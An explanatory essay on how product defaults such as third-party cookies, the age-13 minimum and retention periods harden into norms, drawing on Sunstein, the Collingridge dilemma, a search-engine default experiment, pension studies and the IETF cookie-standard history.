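# How early product defaults become norms before regulators act, and what has changed them

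## What a default is, and when it has become a norm

A default is the setting, limit, name or period that applies unless someone changes it. A phone, for example, keeps the ringtone, screen brightness and wallpaper it came with until its owner changes them. Companies also set a minimum age for users, name features and decide how long to keep the records a service produces. They usually make these choices before a product has many users, and often with little thought. Years later, rivals, customers and courts may treat the choices as normal, although no law requires them.

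Four examples, one of each kind, have histories long enough to study. In the 1990s, the makers of the leading web browsers allowed third-party cookies, small files that sites other than the one being visited store in the browser, often to track people across sites. In 1998, the US Congress required online services to get a parent's permission before collecting data from children under 13, and social media companies then made 13 the minimum age for an account. Tesla named its driver-assistance system "Autopilot", though the system requires the driver to keep watching the road. Search companies, and later the makers of AI chatbots, largely set their own retention periods, the time they keep user data before deleting it.

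Industry made the first choice in only some of these cases. It moved first on the browser setting, the Autopilot name and, for the most part, retention. Legislators chose the age of 13 for a privacy law, and companies then applied it to the separate question of who may join a social network. When several social networks share a minimum age, they may all be trying to stay outside the same law. European law required consent to tracking, and companies designed the consent banners that ask a website's visitors to accept or refuse it.

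The definition is also slightly broader than the everyday meaning of "default", which is a setting the user can change, such as a ringtone. It includes product names, age limits and many retention periods, which users cannot change. A Tesla buyer cannot rename Autopilot, for example. In these cases, the "someone" who must act is the company, or a court or regulator that compels it.

### Standards, conventions and laws

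A technical standard is a shared specification that lets products from different makers work together. The Wi-Fi standard specifies how a router and a laptop exchange encrypted data, while the router's factory setting for encryption, on or off, is a default. Standards in this sense are voluntary. According to the US International Trade Administration, the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade distinguishes them from technical regulations, which governments make mandatory. Firms usually have to negotiate a standard with one another, whereas a single company can set a default quickly.

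A social convention is a regularity that a group keeps up because its members expect it of each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of driving on the right in the United States. Driving on the left would work as well, but each driver has a reason to keep right as long as the others do. A default doesn't need these shared expectations. A browser accepts or refuses cookies even if its user has never wondered about other people's browsers. A default can become a convention once companies and users begin to act on what everyone else's products do. Even then, it may not fit David Hume's eighteenth-century account, described in the encyclopedia, in which a convention benefits everyone who takes part, because the default may mainly benefit the firms that earn money from it.

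A legal rule binds people whether or not they have grown used to it. Legislators can use one to dictate a default, and Tech Policy Press' *How Can Governments Regulate Default Settings to Unlock User-Friendly Features* gives the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, as an example. The law also has defaults of its own. In *Autonomy by Default*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points to contract law, much of which settles questions the parties left open. In the United States, an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason or none unless their contract provides otherwise. In some other legal systems, the default allows dismissal only for cause.

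### Opt-in, opt-out and active choice

Sunstein uses voter registration to distinguish the main designs. Most American states use opt-in, where the practice is off until the person agrees, so citizens must register before they can vote. Oregon, California and some other states have switched to opt-out, where the practice is on until the person refuses. The state registers the residents of voting age it knows about, who can then withdraw. Under active choice, nothing is preset and people must pick an option before going on. For example, a state could withhold a driving licence until the applicant had answered yes or no to registering. Sunstein adds a milder version, prompted choice, in which the state puts the question prominently in front of people but keeps a default for anyone who ignores it.

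These designs can be hard to tell apart on a screen. The website that carries Sunstein's article shows visitors a cookie notice that looks like a question but has a preset answer, because closing the message counts as consent.

Sunstein disputes that active choice is the neutral option. Every question uses up some of people's limited attention, and he would rather have the state register voters, or enrol poor children for free school meals, without making anyone fill in a form. In *Choosing Not to Choose*, Sunstein (2014) went further and argued that insisting on a choice from people who would prefer not to make one can itself be paternalistic. On his account, whether to insist depends largely on the burden of deciding and the harm a wrong decision would do them.

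Sunstein was answering MacKay and Robinson, who had argued that presuming consent to organ donation influences people without engaging their reason, and so intrudes on their autonomy. They preferred to make everyone choose. Sunstein replies that a default is objectionable only when it takes something that should change hands by explicit consent. Nobody minds an employer who sets the office printer to print on one side. But strong majorities in the United States and several European countries disapprove of charitable donation by default, for example if the tax authority sent 1 per cent of everyone's after-tax income to a charity unless they objected. Much of the disagreement over tracking is about whether collecting a browsing history by default is more like setting the printer or donating part of someone's income.

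### A test for hardening

Most defaults never matter much to anyone. A few become de facto norms, practices that rivals copy and that users, courts or officials treat as the expected ones, though no law requires them. Hardening is the process by which a default becomes costly to change because people and firms have come to rely on it. Three markers show how far it has gone:

1. Copying: rivals have adopted the same default.
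2. Expectation: users, courts or officials treat it as what a product of that kind ordinarily does.
3. Dependence: parties other than the maker would lose by a change.

A default becomes hard to reverse mainly because others depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, attributes the difficulty of late regulation to the groups that form around a technology and have an interest in its continuing. For defaults, the most important of these groups are dependent businesses, which are firms that did not set the default but whose income relies on it staying the same. Copying by rivals is weaker evidence of a norm than it looks, because each rival may have chosen the same setting independently for its own reasons.

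A default ringtone meets almost none of the tests for a norm. Phone makers copy each other in supplying one, but each picks its own tune. Owners may recognise the tune, but no court or official has a view on which it should be. If a manufacturer replaced it in an update, some people would miss a call or two, but nobody would lose income, since even the companies that once sold ringtones earned their money from customers who wanted to replace the default.

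Accepting third-party cookies by default meets some markers of a norm more clearly than others. Netscape and Microsoft, whose browsers dominated the early web, both did it. Apple later made its Safari browser stricter, so the default was widely copied but not universal. Advertising networks, and the websites that sold space through them, came to depend on the default because they earned money from the tracking it made possible. (Economists speak of path dependence when investment around an early choice narrows the later ones.) It is doubtful that users expected the default, since many had never heard of these cookies, and leaving a setting alone is not the same as expecting it. Officials also disagreed. American authorities mostly left it to users to object, while the European Union decided in 2009 to require consent. Businesses relied on the default well before the public or regulators had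 accepted it, if they ever did.

### Two browsers with opposite settings

Suppose two companies sell browsers that are identical except for one setting. By default, browser A lets advertisers track people from site to site, and browser B blocks them. Users of either browser can change this from the same menu. After a year, each company issues an update that flips the setting for everyone who hasn't changed it.

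Browser A tracks users by default and browser B does not, until both reverse their settings on the same day. Advertising networks object to browser A's change at once, as do publishers whose ad space is now worth less, and both can calculate their losses. Most users say nothing, and many do not notice. Browser B's change draws complaints from users and privacy groups, and perhaps from a regulator, while advertisers are content. Yet browser B now has the same setting that browser A had the day before, when hardly anyone was complaining about it.

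The setting is the same, so its merits cannot explain that difference. Much of the protest is about losing what people had come to count on. The economists Herz and Taubinsky found a similar pattern in an experiment on fairness. Buyers used to high prices were more likely to regard high prices as fair than buyers used to low ones, and employees used to high wages were more likely to regard low wages as unfair. Applying this result to browser privacy settings is an inference, but it suggests how a year with a setting could change what people think they are owed.

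Habit is only part of the explanation. Users of browser B can also complain, as Sunstein's taxpayers would, that the company took something from them without asking. Users of browser A could have made the same complaint on the first day. If fewer of them did, the most likely reason is that they had never had the protection, so there was no moment when they lost it.

The year before the update would also have gone differently in the two browsers. The law professor Lauren Willis (2014) argued that a default which permits tracking is likely to be too sticky, and one which forbids it too slippery. Inertia, which researchers have measured in experiments, keeps people on a setting whatever they might prefer. But a company that wants the data has a strong reason to keep asking browser B's users to allow tracking, and no one has a comparable reason to keep asking browser A's users to stop it. By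 the time of the update, many of browser B's users might already have allowed tracking. Willis doubted that either default would leave consumers well informed, so even users who had switched may not have understood what they agreed to.

### The Collingridge dilemma

A company can change a default more easily after one year than after fifteen. The best-known account of the general problem is in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. He argued that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they foresee them while they can still change the technology, which is seldom the case. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes the central passage. In a technology's early stages, when it can be controlled, "not enough can be known about its ..." to justify controlling it. Once the consequences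 are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge gave the example of the car, whose design and use were easy to alter in 1908, when nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time the damage was easy to see, the car was very hard to change.

He called the obstacle to late change entrenchment, meaning that technologies come to depend on one another, so altering one requires altering many. Defaults are an unusual case because they are often among the easiest parts of a product to change technically. A new setting may take one line of code, and a new retention period one number. They become hard to change because people come to expect them and earn income from them. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, writes of early choices that may have "ossified into norms, market positions or regulation", a list close to the three markers.

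*Social Control of Technological Risks* rejects a literal reading of the dilemma, under which all regulation of technology would be hopeless, because the historical record includes large reductions in pollution and decades of very safe civil aviation. New technologies often carry familiar risks, so regulators can know enough in time. A pollutant's chemistry, for example, is the same whether the machine emitting it is new or old. But the article treats risks as hard cases when they depend heavily on how people and institutions respond to an innovation, and a default has its effects almost entirely through how people respond.

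In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) identify three assumptions behind the dilemma, about timing, knowledge and who has the power to act. They note that Collingridge was not very specific about "early" and "late". The markers suggest one way to define "late" for Collingridge's purposes: a default is late once other people's income depends on it, which can happen within a few years of a product's launch.

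Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. He advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to undo. Later writers have often overlooked this advice. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, observe that researchers cite the dilemma far more than they engage with his arguments, including his point that competition can narrow the range of options anyone considers. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* finds that most governments concentrate on predicting AI's harms, although Collingridge saw more promise in keeping decisions reversible.

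Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and a developer who cannot foresee the harm cannot tell how much to spend. He also thinks that people can foresee some effects of most technologies, though less than they would know in hindsight; a planner considering the electric car in 1990 could forecast far more than a carmaker in 1908. Cost is less of an obstacle for defaults than for cars, at least at first, because a company can keep a setting changeable for almost nothing until others depend on it. A rule written in those first years can also become hard to change, as the age of 13 did, which is one reason the case for early regulation remains open to argument.

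## Why users keep the setting they are given

People keep a preset option for at least four reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

The most obvious cause is the effort of switching. A user has to find the right menu or think through an unfamiliar decision, and may decide the gain isn't worth the effort. Another cause is inattention, where the user never weighs the options. Effort mainly deters people who would gain little from a change, while inattention can keep people for years on a setting they would strongly prefer to leave.

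Some users keep a setting because they read it as advice, assuming that the company or employer behind it knows more than they do and picked something sensible. Others have never tried the alternative and think it is worse than it is. Economists use the term "experience good" for a product whose quality people can judge only by using it, and a default can keep people from ever using it.

Active choice removes the first two causes because the user has to stop and answer. It probably weakens the third, but it does little about the fourth, because someone choosing between a familiar product and one they have never used will often pick the familiar one.

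### An experiment with search engines

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested several of these causes on people's own computers. They wanted to know why Google handles about 90 per cent of the world's web searches, and how much of that share comes from being the default in Chrome, Google's browser. Google's main rival on US desktops is Microsoft's Bing, the default in Microsoft's Edge browser.

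In March and April 2024, researchers recruited US adults through Prolific, an online survey panel. The 2,354 desktop users who took part installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used, so the researchers did not have to rely on participants' memories. About 96 per cent of participants used Google at the start, and the researchers randomly assigned these users to four groups.

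| Group | What the researchers did | People analysed | Bing's share of searches, late in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Showed them how to change their bookmarks | 52 | 1% |
| Active Choice | Made them choose a search engine and showed them how to set it | 149 | 2.5% |
| Default Change | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left them alone | 136 | 40% |
| Switch Bonus | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for 14 days, then made them choose | 1,059 | 22% |

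The Switch Bonus share leaves out people for whom the researchers had altered Bing's results pages.

Google users in the Active Choice group were asked to choose a search engine and given step-by-step instructions for switching. Almost all chose Google, and only 1.2 per cent moved to Bing.

In the Default Change group, 81 per cent took the $10. The payment ended after two days, and the researchers gave no further instructions. These participants knew where to find the setting because they had just changed it themselves, but Bing still had 66 per cent of their searches after one week, 60 per cent after two weeks and 46 per cent after two months.

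Of every 100 Google users who receive this offer, 81 accept. After two months, 46 per cent of those 81, or about 37 people, still use Bing. This calculation treats a share of searches as a share of people, which makes little difference because few participants used both search engines. The researchers' own figure for the whole group is similar, levelling off at 40 per cent after four weeks. If the same 100 people instead just had to choose a search engine, about one would move to Bing.

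In an exit survey of people who had stayed with Bing, 38 per cent, or roughly 14 of the 37, said they preferred it. Another 42 per cent, or roughly 16, had forgotten to switch back or thought it too much effort.

The Switch Bonus group helps to separate the effect of experience from that of inattention. After two weeks on Bing, its members had to make an active choice, so nobody could stay on Bing just by forgetting about it. A third of those who had switched for $10 kept Bing. Across the whole group, including people who refused the money, Bing's share at the end was almost nine times its share in the Active Choice group, which had made the same choice with the same instructions but without using Bing first.

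After trying Bing, the Google users also raised their rating of its overall quality by about half a point on a five-point scale comparing the two search engines, which closed roughly a third of the gap with Google. Of those who stayed and answered the exit survey, 66 per cent said that Bing was better than they had expected and 57 per cent that they had got used to it. For some participants, the researchers had secretly reversed the order of the results on each Bing page. These people rated the relevance of Bing's links only slightly lower than they had before trying it, so Google users had expected Bing's normal results to be almost as poor as the reversed ones.

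Participants who started on Bing behaved differently. When they had to choose, 14 per cent switched to Google, and using Google for two weeks beforehand made no clear difference. They seem to have already known what Google was like, so inattention or the effort of switching better explains why they had stayed with Bing. These results come from only 65 people across two groups.

### How much each cause matters

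Allcott and colleagues used the differences between groups to estimate the size of each cause. The effort of switching came out at less than half a cent for every two weeks of use. About 34 per cent of users were permanently inattentive, meaning that they would stay on any default indefinitely. Leaving out the tiny cost of switching, their model gives the share of users on the default as

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *p*

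where *a* is the share who never pay attention and *p* is the share of everyone else who would pick the default. In Chrome, where Google is the default, about 97 per cent of attentive users pick Google. Its share is therefore 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.97, or about 98 per cent. If Bing were the default, everyone would have some experience of it, and about 18 per cent of attentive users would then prefer it. Bing's share would be 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.18, or about 46 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent when Google is the default. The people and the search engines are the same in both cases.

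A small change in opinion can have a large effect because many people barely prefer one search engine to another. After using Bing for two weeks, the typical Chrome user valued it at only about 21 cents more per fortnight than before. But an offer of $1 had been enough to give Bing 31 per cent of a group's searches.

The causes also reinforce each other. Across the US desktop market, the model predicts that removing effort and inattention alone would leave Google's share almost unchanged. Correcting users' beliefs about quality would lower it by about 9 percentage points. Doing both would lower it by 13 and raise Bing's share from 11 to 24 per cent. The combined effect is larger because many users don't think about switching, and would underestimate Bing if they did.

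The sample limits how far these numbers apply elsewhere. Participants were younger, better educated and better paid than US adults in general, and people who answer surveys for money may be unusually willing to change a setting for $10. The study covered only desktop browsers, and switching may be harder on a phone. The final analysis included only 1,461 people. About 110 people in the Default Change group accepted the offer, so by a standard calculation the 46 per cent figure could be off by about nine points in either direction. The plausible range for permanent inattention is also wide, from 20 to 41 per cent, and a two-month study cannot directly show that inattention is permanent.

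Microsoft supplied data for a separate part of the research, three authors have worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth has done litigation consulting for Google. The research team registered its analysis plan before collecting data, which left it less freedom to choose among results afterwards.

The experiment provides little evidence on whether users keep defaults because they take them as advice, since participants knew that researchers were paying them to use Bing and had no reason to see this as a recommendation. Most of the evidence for that explanation comes from older research.

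### Pensions and the older evidence

Much of that research concerns 401(k) plans, the retirement savings accounts that many US employers offer. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) compared employees who had to sign up for such a plan with later recruits whose employer enrolled them unless they refused. Participation was significantly higher among the later recruits. Many of them also kept the default contribution rate and the default fund, a combination that few earlier employees had picked. Madrian and Shea attributed this partly to inertia and partly to employees treating the default as investment advice. Laibson, Madrian and Choi reviewed the studies that followed and found that automatic enrolment raised participation by 26 to 91 percentage points.

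Effort seems to matter more for pensions than for search engines. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) estimates the cost of switching at about $250, lower than earlier estimates but far above anything in the search experiment. Much of this cost may come from making the decision. *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) reports an experiment in Afghanistan that randomly assigned employees to different versions of a savings account linked to their salaries. Enrolling people by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as adding 50 per cent to whatever they saved. The paper concludes that this happened mainly because people put the present ahead of the future and find it hard to think through different savings scenarios.

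*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) looked beyond pensions, combining 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, that compared opt-in with opt-out. On average, opt-out raised uptake of the preset option by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. The results varied a great deal. The default had a clear effect in the expected direction in 46 cases, had no clear effect in ten, and backfired in two. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and smaller for environmental choices.

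To explain the variation, two raters scored each study on three possible causes: advice, ease and endowment. Endowment is the feeling that the preset option is already one's own, so that giving it up counts as a loss. Browser B's users might have felt this when their protection disappeared. Defaults had larger effects where the raters saw more advice or endowment, but ease made no detectable difference. That fits the negligible switching cost in the search experiment, although few of the studies had varied the effort of opting out. In practice that effort can vary a lot. Chile once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, but later required a notarised statement.

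### Why later estimates are smaller

More recent research on pensions has followed employees for longer and found smaller effects on savings. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine US firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic annual increases in contributions, or both. It compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. In the long run, the policies raised saving by an average of 0.6 per cent of income. The methods of earlier studies would have given an estimate of 2.6 per cent.

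Part of the gap closed because employees who were not automatically enrolled raised their contributions themselves. Many others changed jobs before they were entitled to keep their employer's contributions, and departing employees took out 42 per cent of their balances in cash. Employees also rejected automatic increases more often than earlier research had suggested. In a wider set of 21 plans, only 43 per cent accepted the first increase, and 29 per cent the third. In data from more than 100 US plans and a British panel, Choukhmane also found that gains were large after 12 months but modest after 36. Reuter, reviewing this research, adds that people borrowed to finance some of the extra saving.

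These results are mostly about savings, which depend on much more than one setting. An employee can keep the default contribution for years and then undo its effect by cashing out. The effect of a browser setting that allows tracking is harder to undo, since it continues for as long as the setting stays on. But the pension studies give reason not to judge any default by its first few months. The search experiment does too, since after two months Bing had lost more than half of its initial share among those who accepted the offer.

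An average of published studies can also be too high because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, a problem called publication bias. Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how options are presented that leaves people free to choose. An analysis of 447 nudge effects, described on the research blog Data Colada, found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected the same data for missing studies and found almost no effect. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) gives that corrected average as 0.04, and another team's as approximately zero. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result for climate policy.

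The implications for defaults are less clear, since defaults are only one of the techniques in that average. Data Colada objected that pooling such different studies produces a meaningless number, and Maier's team accepted in a reply, Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, that the variety was an important issue. The team had also allowed that some nudges might work even if the average one does not. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested their own collection of studies for bias and found that, if anything, studies with large effects seemed to be missing, but they advised caution because the results varied so much. Their average of 27 percentage points is therefore a poor guide to what any particular default will do. Individual experiments, such as the one on search, are stronger evidence that defaults matter.

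### Do defaults last because people like them?

A company accused of exploiting inertia can reply that people keep its default because they like it. Google has argued something similar, attributing its success to quality and saying the competition is "only a click away".

A default can suit most of the people who never chose it, and this is largely true of Google in search. Almost everyone who had to choose a search engine chose Google, and 61 per cent of users rated it a lot better than Bing. Even when users were offered $25 to switch to Bing, about a quarter of searches stayed with Google. Allcott and colleagues estimate that making Bing the default in every browser would leave users worse off by an average of $73 a year, because many inattentive people would be stuck with a search engine they liked much less.

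What people like depends partly on what they have used. Hardly anyone wanted Bing when asked without first trying it, but a third of those who were paid $10 to switch to it wanted to keep it two weeks later. More than half of Google users also said they used Google partly because it was their browser's default.

Usage figures cannot settle the question either. After two months, the 16 or so people who had not got round to leaving Bing looked the same in the search records as the 14 who preferred it. A count of users would have shown 37 apparently satisfied customers. Any default that has lasted for years presents the same problem, because its users include people who like it, people who have never tried anything else and people who have never thought about it.

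People may also learn less from trying a different privacy setting than from trying a different search engine. They can judge search results within seconds, but someone whose browser blocks tracking for two weeks may notice no difference and be no surer whether they want it.

Allcott and colleagues suggest having users try another search engine before they choose one. Their model predicts that if browsers started with Bing and required users to choose after two weeks, Google's share would fall by 15 percentage points and users would be no worse off on average. They accept that this would be hard to put into practice. Asking Chrome users to choose at the start would shift share by only 1.3 points, though a simple choice can have a larger effect in other markets. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) found that browser choice screens in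 the European Union increased Firefox use.

None of the four causes explains why companies keep a default. The third of users who never think about the setting would accept a browser that blocks tracking as readily as one that allows it, so their inattention cannot be why the leading browsers allowed it. It should even make a default easier for the company to change, since these users would keep the new setting too. If some attentive users wanted a different setting, a rival could win them over by offering it.

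When a whole industry keeps the same default for years, the more likely explanation is that firms gain from it. Google spent $26 billion a year to be the default search engine in browsers and on Android devices, according to a 2024 US court ruling that Allcott and colleagues cite. They explained in ProMarket that Google has agreements to share revenue with Apple and other browser makers. A browser maker that switched to another search engine would put that income at risk, even if none of its users noticed the change.

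## How other businesses come to depend on a setting: third-party cookies

Many defaults, unlike Google's place in search, earn money for companies that neither paid for them nor helped choose them. Netscape released the first browser with cookies in September 1994, and advertising companies that barely existed at the time later built their businesses around third-party cookies. By March 1997 they were fighting a technical standard requiring browser makers to switch those cookies off.

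### How a third-party cookie works

A web server handles each request from a browser separately, with no record of earlier ones. This made online shops hard to build, because the server could not tell what a shopper had already put in the basket. Netscape introduced cookies to solve this problem for one of its customers. The server sends the browser a short piece of text, often an identification number, and the browser sends it back with each later request.

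There is no special type of file called a third-party cookie. WebKit, the project that develops the software inside Apple's Safari browser, explains that a cookie counts as third-party when the browser sends or accepts it while loading something from a site other than the one in the address bar. An advertising company can use this to follow a reader from one site to another:

1. The reader opens news.example, and the page tells the browser to fetch an advertisement from adtech.example.
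2. The browser fetches it without asking, and normally tells adtech.example which page the advertisement is for.
3. Along with the advertisement, adtech.example sends a cookie containing a new number, say 4821, and the browser stores it.
4. The next day the reader opens blog.example, which also carries advertisements from adtech.example. The browser requests one and sends back the number 4821.
5. The advertising company can now record that the same browser visited both pages.

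A company with advertisements on thousands of sites can build a long history of what someone reads. It does not need the person's name, although it can add the name later if a site passes it on. The default matters because the method works only if the browser accepts the cookie in step 3.

### A standard that said "off"

In December 1995 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes technical standards for the internet, formed a small group to standardise cookies. David Kristol, an engineer at Bell Labs, led the group and later wrote its history. Its members included Lou Montulli, who had written Netscape's original specification. Kristol had proposed a simpler design, in which a browser would return information only to the server that had sent it. The group soon decided to start from Netscape's version, then 15 months old, because so many people already used it that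 any new design would have had to work alongside it.

The group identified third-party cookies as a threat to privacy in February 1996. Someone who visits a news site might expect a cookie from that site, but has no reason to expect one from an advertising company. Koen Holtman, a Dutch participant, realized that companies could use these cookies to build profiles, and convinced the others that Europeans in particular would object. The danger was still theoretical, and most of the group barely knew that advertising networks existed. DoubleClick, which soon became one of the most prominent, had been incorporated only the month before.

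The IETF published the standard, *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Kristol and Montulli, 1997), in February 1997 as RFC 2109. Under it, browsers were to refuse most third-party cookies, though they could offer a setting that allowed them, "so long as these override options default to 'off'". But IETF standards are voluntary, and both Netscape and Microsoft left third-party cookies on by default. Netscape did add a control that let users block them.

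### The fourteen months before publication

The standard took fourteen months from the group's first meeting to publication, though the text was essentially complete after seven. The rest of the time was spent on review, partly because the IETF's steering group wanted stronger privacy wording. In October 1996, for example, it questioned whether reading a page's source code was an adequate way for users to learn which other sites their browser would contact. The web changed a great deal during this time.

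| | December 1995 | February 1997 | Consequence for the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsers | Netscape dominated and Internet Explorer barely existed | Internet Explorer had 20 to 30 per cent of the market and misread the new cookies | The IETF had to revise the standard at once |
| Online shopping | Just beginning | Shops had invested in software that used Netscape's cookies | Shops had less reason to switch |
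| Advertising networks | Hardly any | Common, and many relied on third-party cookies | The networks campaigned against the default |

Anyone could have joined the early discussions, but the advertising networks did not because they did not know the IETF was writing a standard. One participant warned in August 1996 that the rule would hurt online commerce. A member of the steering group replied that he could not see how it would significantly harm advertising services, and the subject did not come up again for months.

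The standard would have met fewer opponents if the IETF had published it in July 1996, but it might still have failed. The draft had been public since February of that year, and Netscape employed one of its two named authors. Netscape could have changed its default without waiting for the final version, but it chose not to.

### The networks object

Merriman (1997), writing for DoubleClick, objected on the IETF's mailing list less than a month after the new rule was published. He argued that turning third-party cookies off by default was the same as banning them, "because 99% of the population will see no reason to change the default". Advertising networks used the cookies to count how many people saw an advertisement, limit how often each person saw it and match advertisements to interests. Under the rule, he wrote, the largest websites could still do all this with their own visitors, but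 the networks that brought in money for smaller sites could not. He suggested keeping the rule as an option that was off by default.

Merriman offered no evidence for the 99 per cent, but he was right that few people would change the setting. In 2001 the measurement company WebSideStory found that users had rejected fewer than 1 per cent of cookies in over a billion page views. That figure does not show that users approved of cookies. Both sides in the argument expected most users to keep the default, so neither would settle for an option in a menu.

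Hedlund (1997), who had taken the group's notes, replied within hours. He wrote that DoubleClick had built its business on a loophole, that the group had always meant to close it, and that it was deplorable to ask for a change in an agreed standard for commercial gain. Small websites also had something to lose, because they could earn money just by adding a few lines of code that fetched advertisements from DoubleClick. Steve Madere of DejaNews, a site for searching online discussions, argued in a message quoted by Hardie (1997) that advertising would pay for most useful services on the web, and that advertisers needed to know how many different people had seen their advertisements. Kristol pointed out that websites could still use DoubleClick under the standard, since a browser could still fetch its advertisements. The rule threatened the tracking that made those advertisements more valuable.

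Microsoft's representative, Goland, objected for other reasons. He wrote that the IETF was "not a social engineering organization" and had no business deciding what a browser showed its users (Goland, 1997). He argued that ordinary people did not want to know about cookies, and that browser makers would have to pay for the support calls when people asked about them. In another message, he predicted that the networks would avoid the rule by having websites pass the data on to them, which would raise costs for small sites without improving privacy.

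He was partly right. After Safari tightened its restrictions two decades later, tracking companies began storing their identifiers in the browser storage belonging to the site being visited. Some websites also gave trackers an address under the site's own name, so the browser would not recognise them as third parties. Apple had to keep adding countermeasures. But these workarounds are a reason to think the rule would have been incomplete, and the networks' strong opposition suggests that they did not expect a workaround to be an adequate substitute.

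### Why Netscape and Microsoft sided with the advertisers

Neither company got most of its income from advertising networks. According to Kristol, they were giving their browsers away, or nearly giving them away, to win market share, while selling server software to the businesses that ran websites. Those businesses wanted advertising, and the networks that supplied it wanted to target it. Blocking third-party cookies to please browser users would have annoyed the businesses that bought the server software.

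This is one participant's interpretation. The two companies had rejected his standard, and he cites no internal documents, but his account fits what they did. It also explains why better protection for users was not enough of a selling point, even while the two browsers were competing fiercely for them. Most users did not know about the setting, so neither company could expect to win many by changing it.

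The privacy threat was also still hypothetical in 1997, when journalists asked Kristol whether he knew of any actual violations and he had to say no. Evidence emerged in January 2000, after DoubleClick had merged with Abacus Direct, which held a large marketing database. Reports that the company had compiled profiles of 100,000 internet users without their knowledge led to a federal investigation. By then the default had been in place for more than five years. Collingridge's dilemma describes this sequence well, except that the engineers had foreseen the harm in 1996. They lacked proof and the power to make anyone act.

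### The revised standard of 2000

The IETF spent another three and a half years revising the standard. After 69 messages about third-party cookies in a single week, the chair of the working group halted the discussion because it was holding up other work. One proposed compromise was the "certified cookie", which would carry an independently audited statement of how a company would use the data. Users could then have told their browsers which uses to accept. By August 1997 the discussion had stopped making progress, so Kristol took the privacy rules out, got agreement on the technical parts and put the rules back in February 1998. To his surprise, nobody objected. The steering group then delayed the document for two more years while it produced separate guidance on privacy.

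The revised standard, RFC 2965 (IETF, 2000), replaced the first one in October 2000 and kept the same default. The major browser makers largely ignored it, partly because it used a new format for sending cookies, which was meant to avoid problems in older browsers. Websites had little reason to adopt the format until enough browsers supported it, and browser makers had little reason to support it until websites used it. Competition between browsers had also died down, so people were replacing their browsers less often.

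These obstacles explain why the new format failed, but not why the default stayed the same. Any browser maker could have refused third-party cookies in the old format without waiting for websites or rivals. The companies ignored that part of the standard because they did not want to follow it. The standard's opponents were probably silent in 1998 because they no longer needed to argue, since Microsoft and Netscape had reportedly decided by mid-1997 not to implement it.

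The default became harder to change in three stages. First, browsers and servers adopted Netscape's cookies. Then other companies built businesses that depended on them. When the standard threatened their income, those companies organised to resist it, and the companies that controlled the setting sympathised with them.

### Path dependence and its critics

The best-known example of path dependence is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David described in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typists learned the layout most offices used, and offices bought the layout most typists knew. Because retraining was expensive, QWERTY's early lead became permanent, and David argued that this kept a faster rival layout from replacing it.

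W. Brian Arthur, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), showed mathematically how this can happen when a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Suppose website owners choose, one at a time, between two advertising networks. One network matches advertisements to the page, and the other tracks visitors. Half of the owners value the page-based network at 10 and the tracking network at 6, and the other half value them the other way round. Each site that joins a network makes it worth 1 more to every owner, because a bigger network attracts more advertisers.

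At first, owners join the network they prefer. Eventually, by chance, one network gets five sites ahead. If tracking has five sites and its rival has none, an owner who prefers page-based advertising would get 6 + 5 = 11 from tracking and 10 from the page-based network, and so would choose tracking. Every later owner would also choose tracking, so its lead would keep growing. If more of the early owners had preferred page-based advertising, the page-based network would have won instead. Reversing the outcome also becomes more expensive as the lead grows. When tracking is five sites ahead, a payment of just over 1 would persuade the next owner who prefers page-based advertising to join the page-based network. When tracking is 100 sites ahead, the payment would have to be just over 96.

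Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often get stuck with the worse option in this way. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they argued that the evidence for a faster keyboard was poor. Much of it came from trials associated with August Dvorak, who had patented the rival layout, and a later government study found no benefit from retraining typists. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they added that an outcome that depends on its history is a failure only if people could have known about a better option and switching would have been worthwhile. They think this is rare, because anyone who stands to profit from the better option has a reason to organise the switch, for example by subsidising the first people to move.

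Third-party cookies meet some of these conditions. The engineers knew of an alternative in 1996, and changing the setting would have taken browser makers almost no technical work. It is less clear that the alternative was better overall, since nobody had weighed users' privacy against the websites that tracking helped to fund. The usual remedy was also weak, because there was little profit in organising the users who disliked tracking and might have gained from a change. They were numerous, mostly unaware of it and not paying for their browsers. The example with two networks leaves out the privacy of the websites' visitors.

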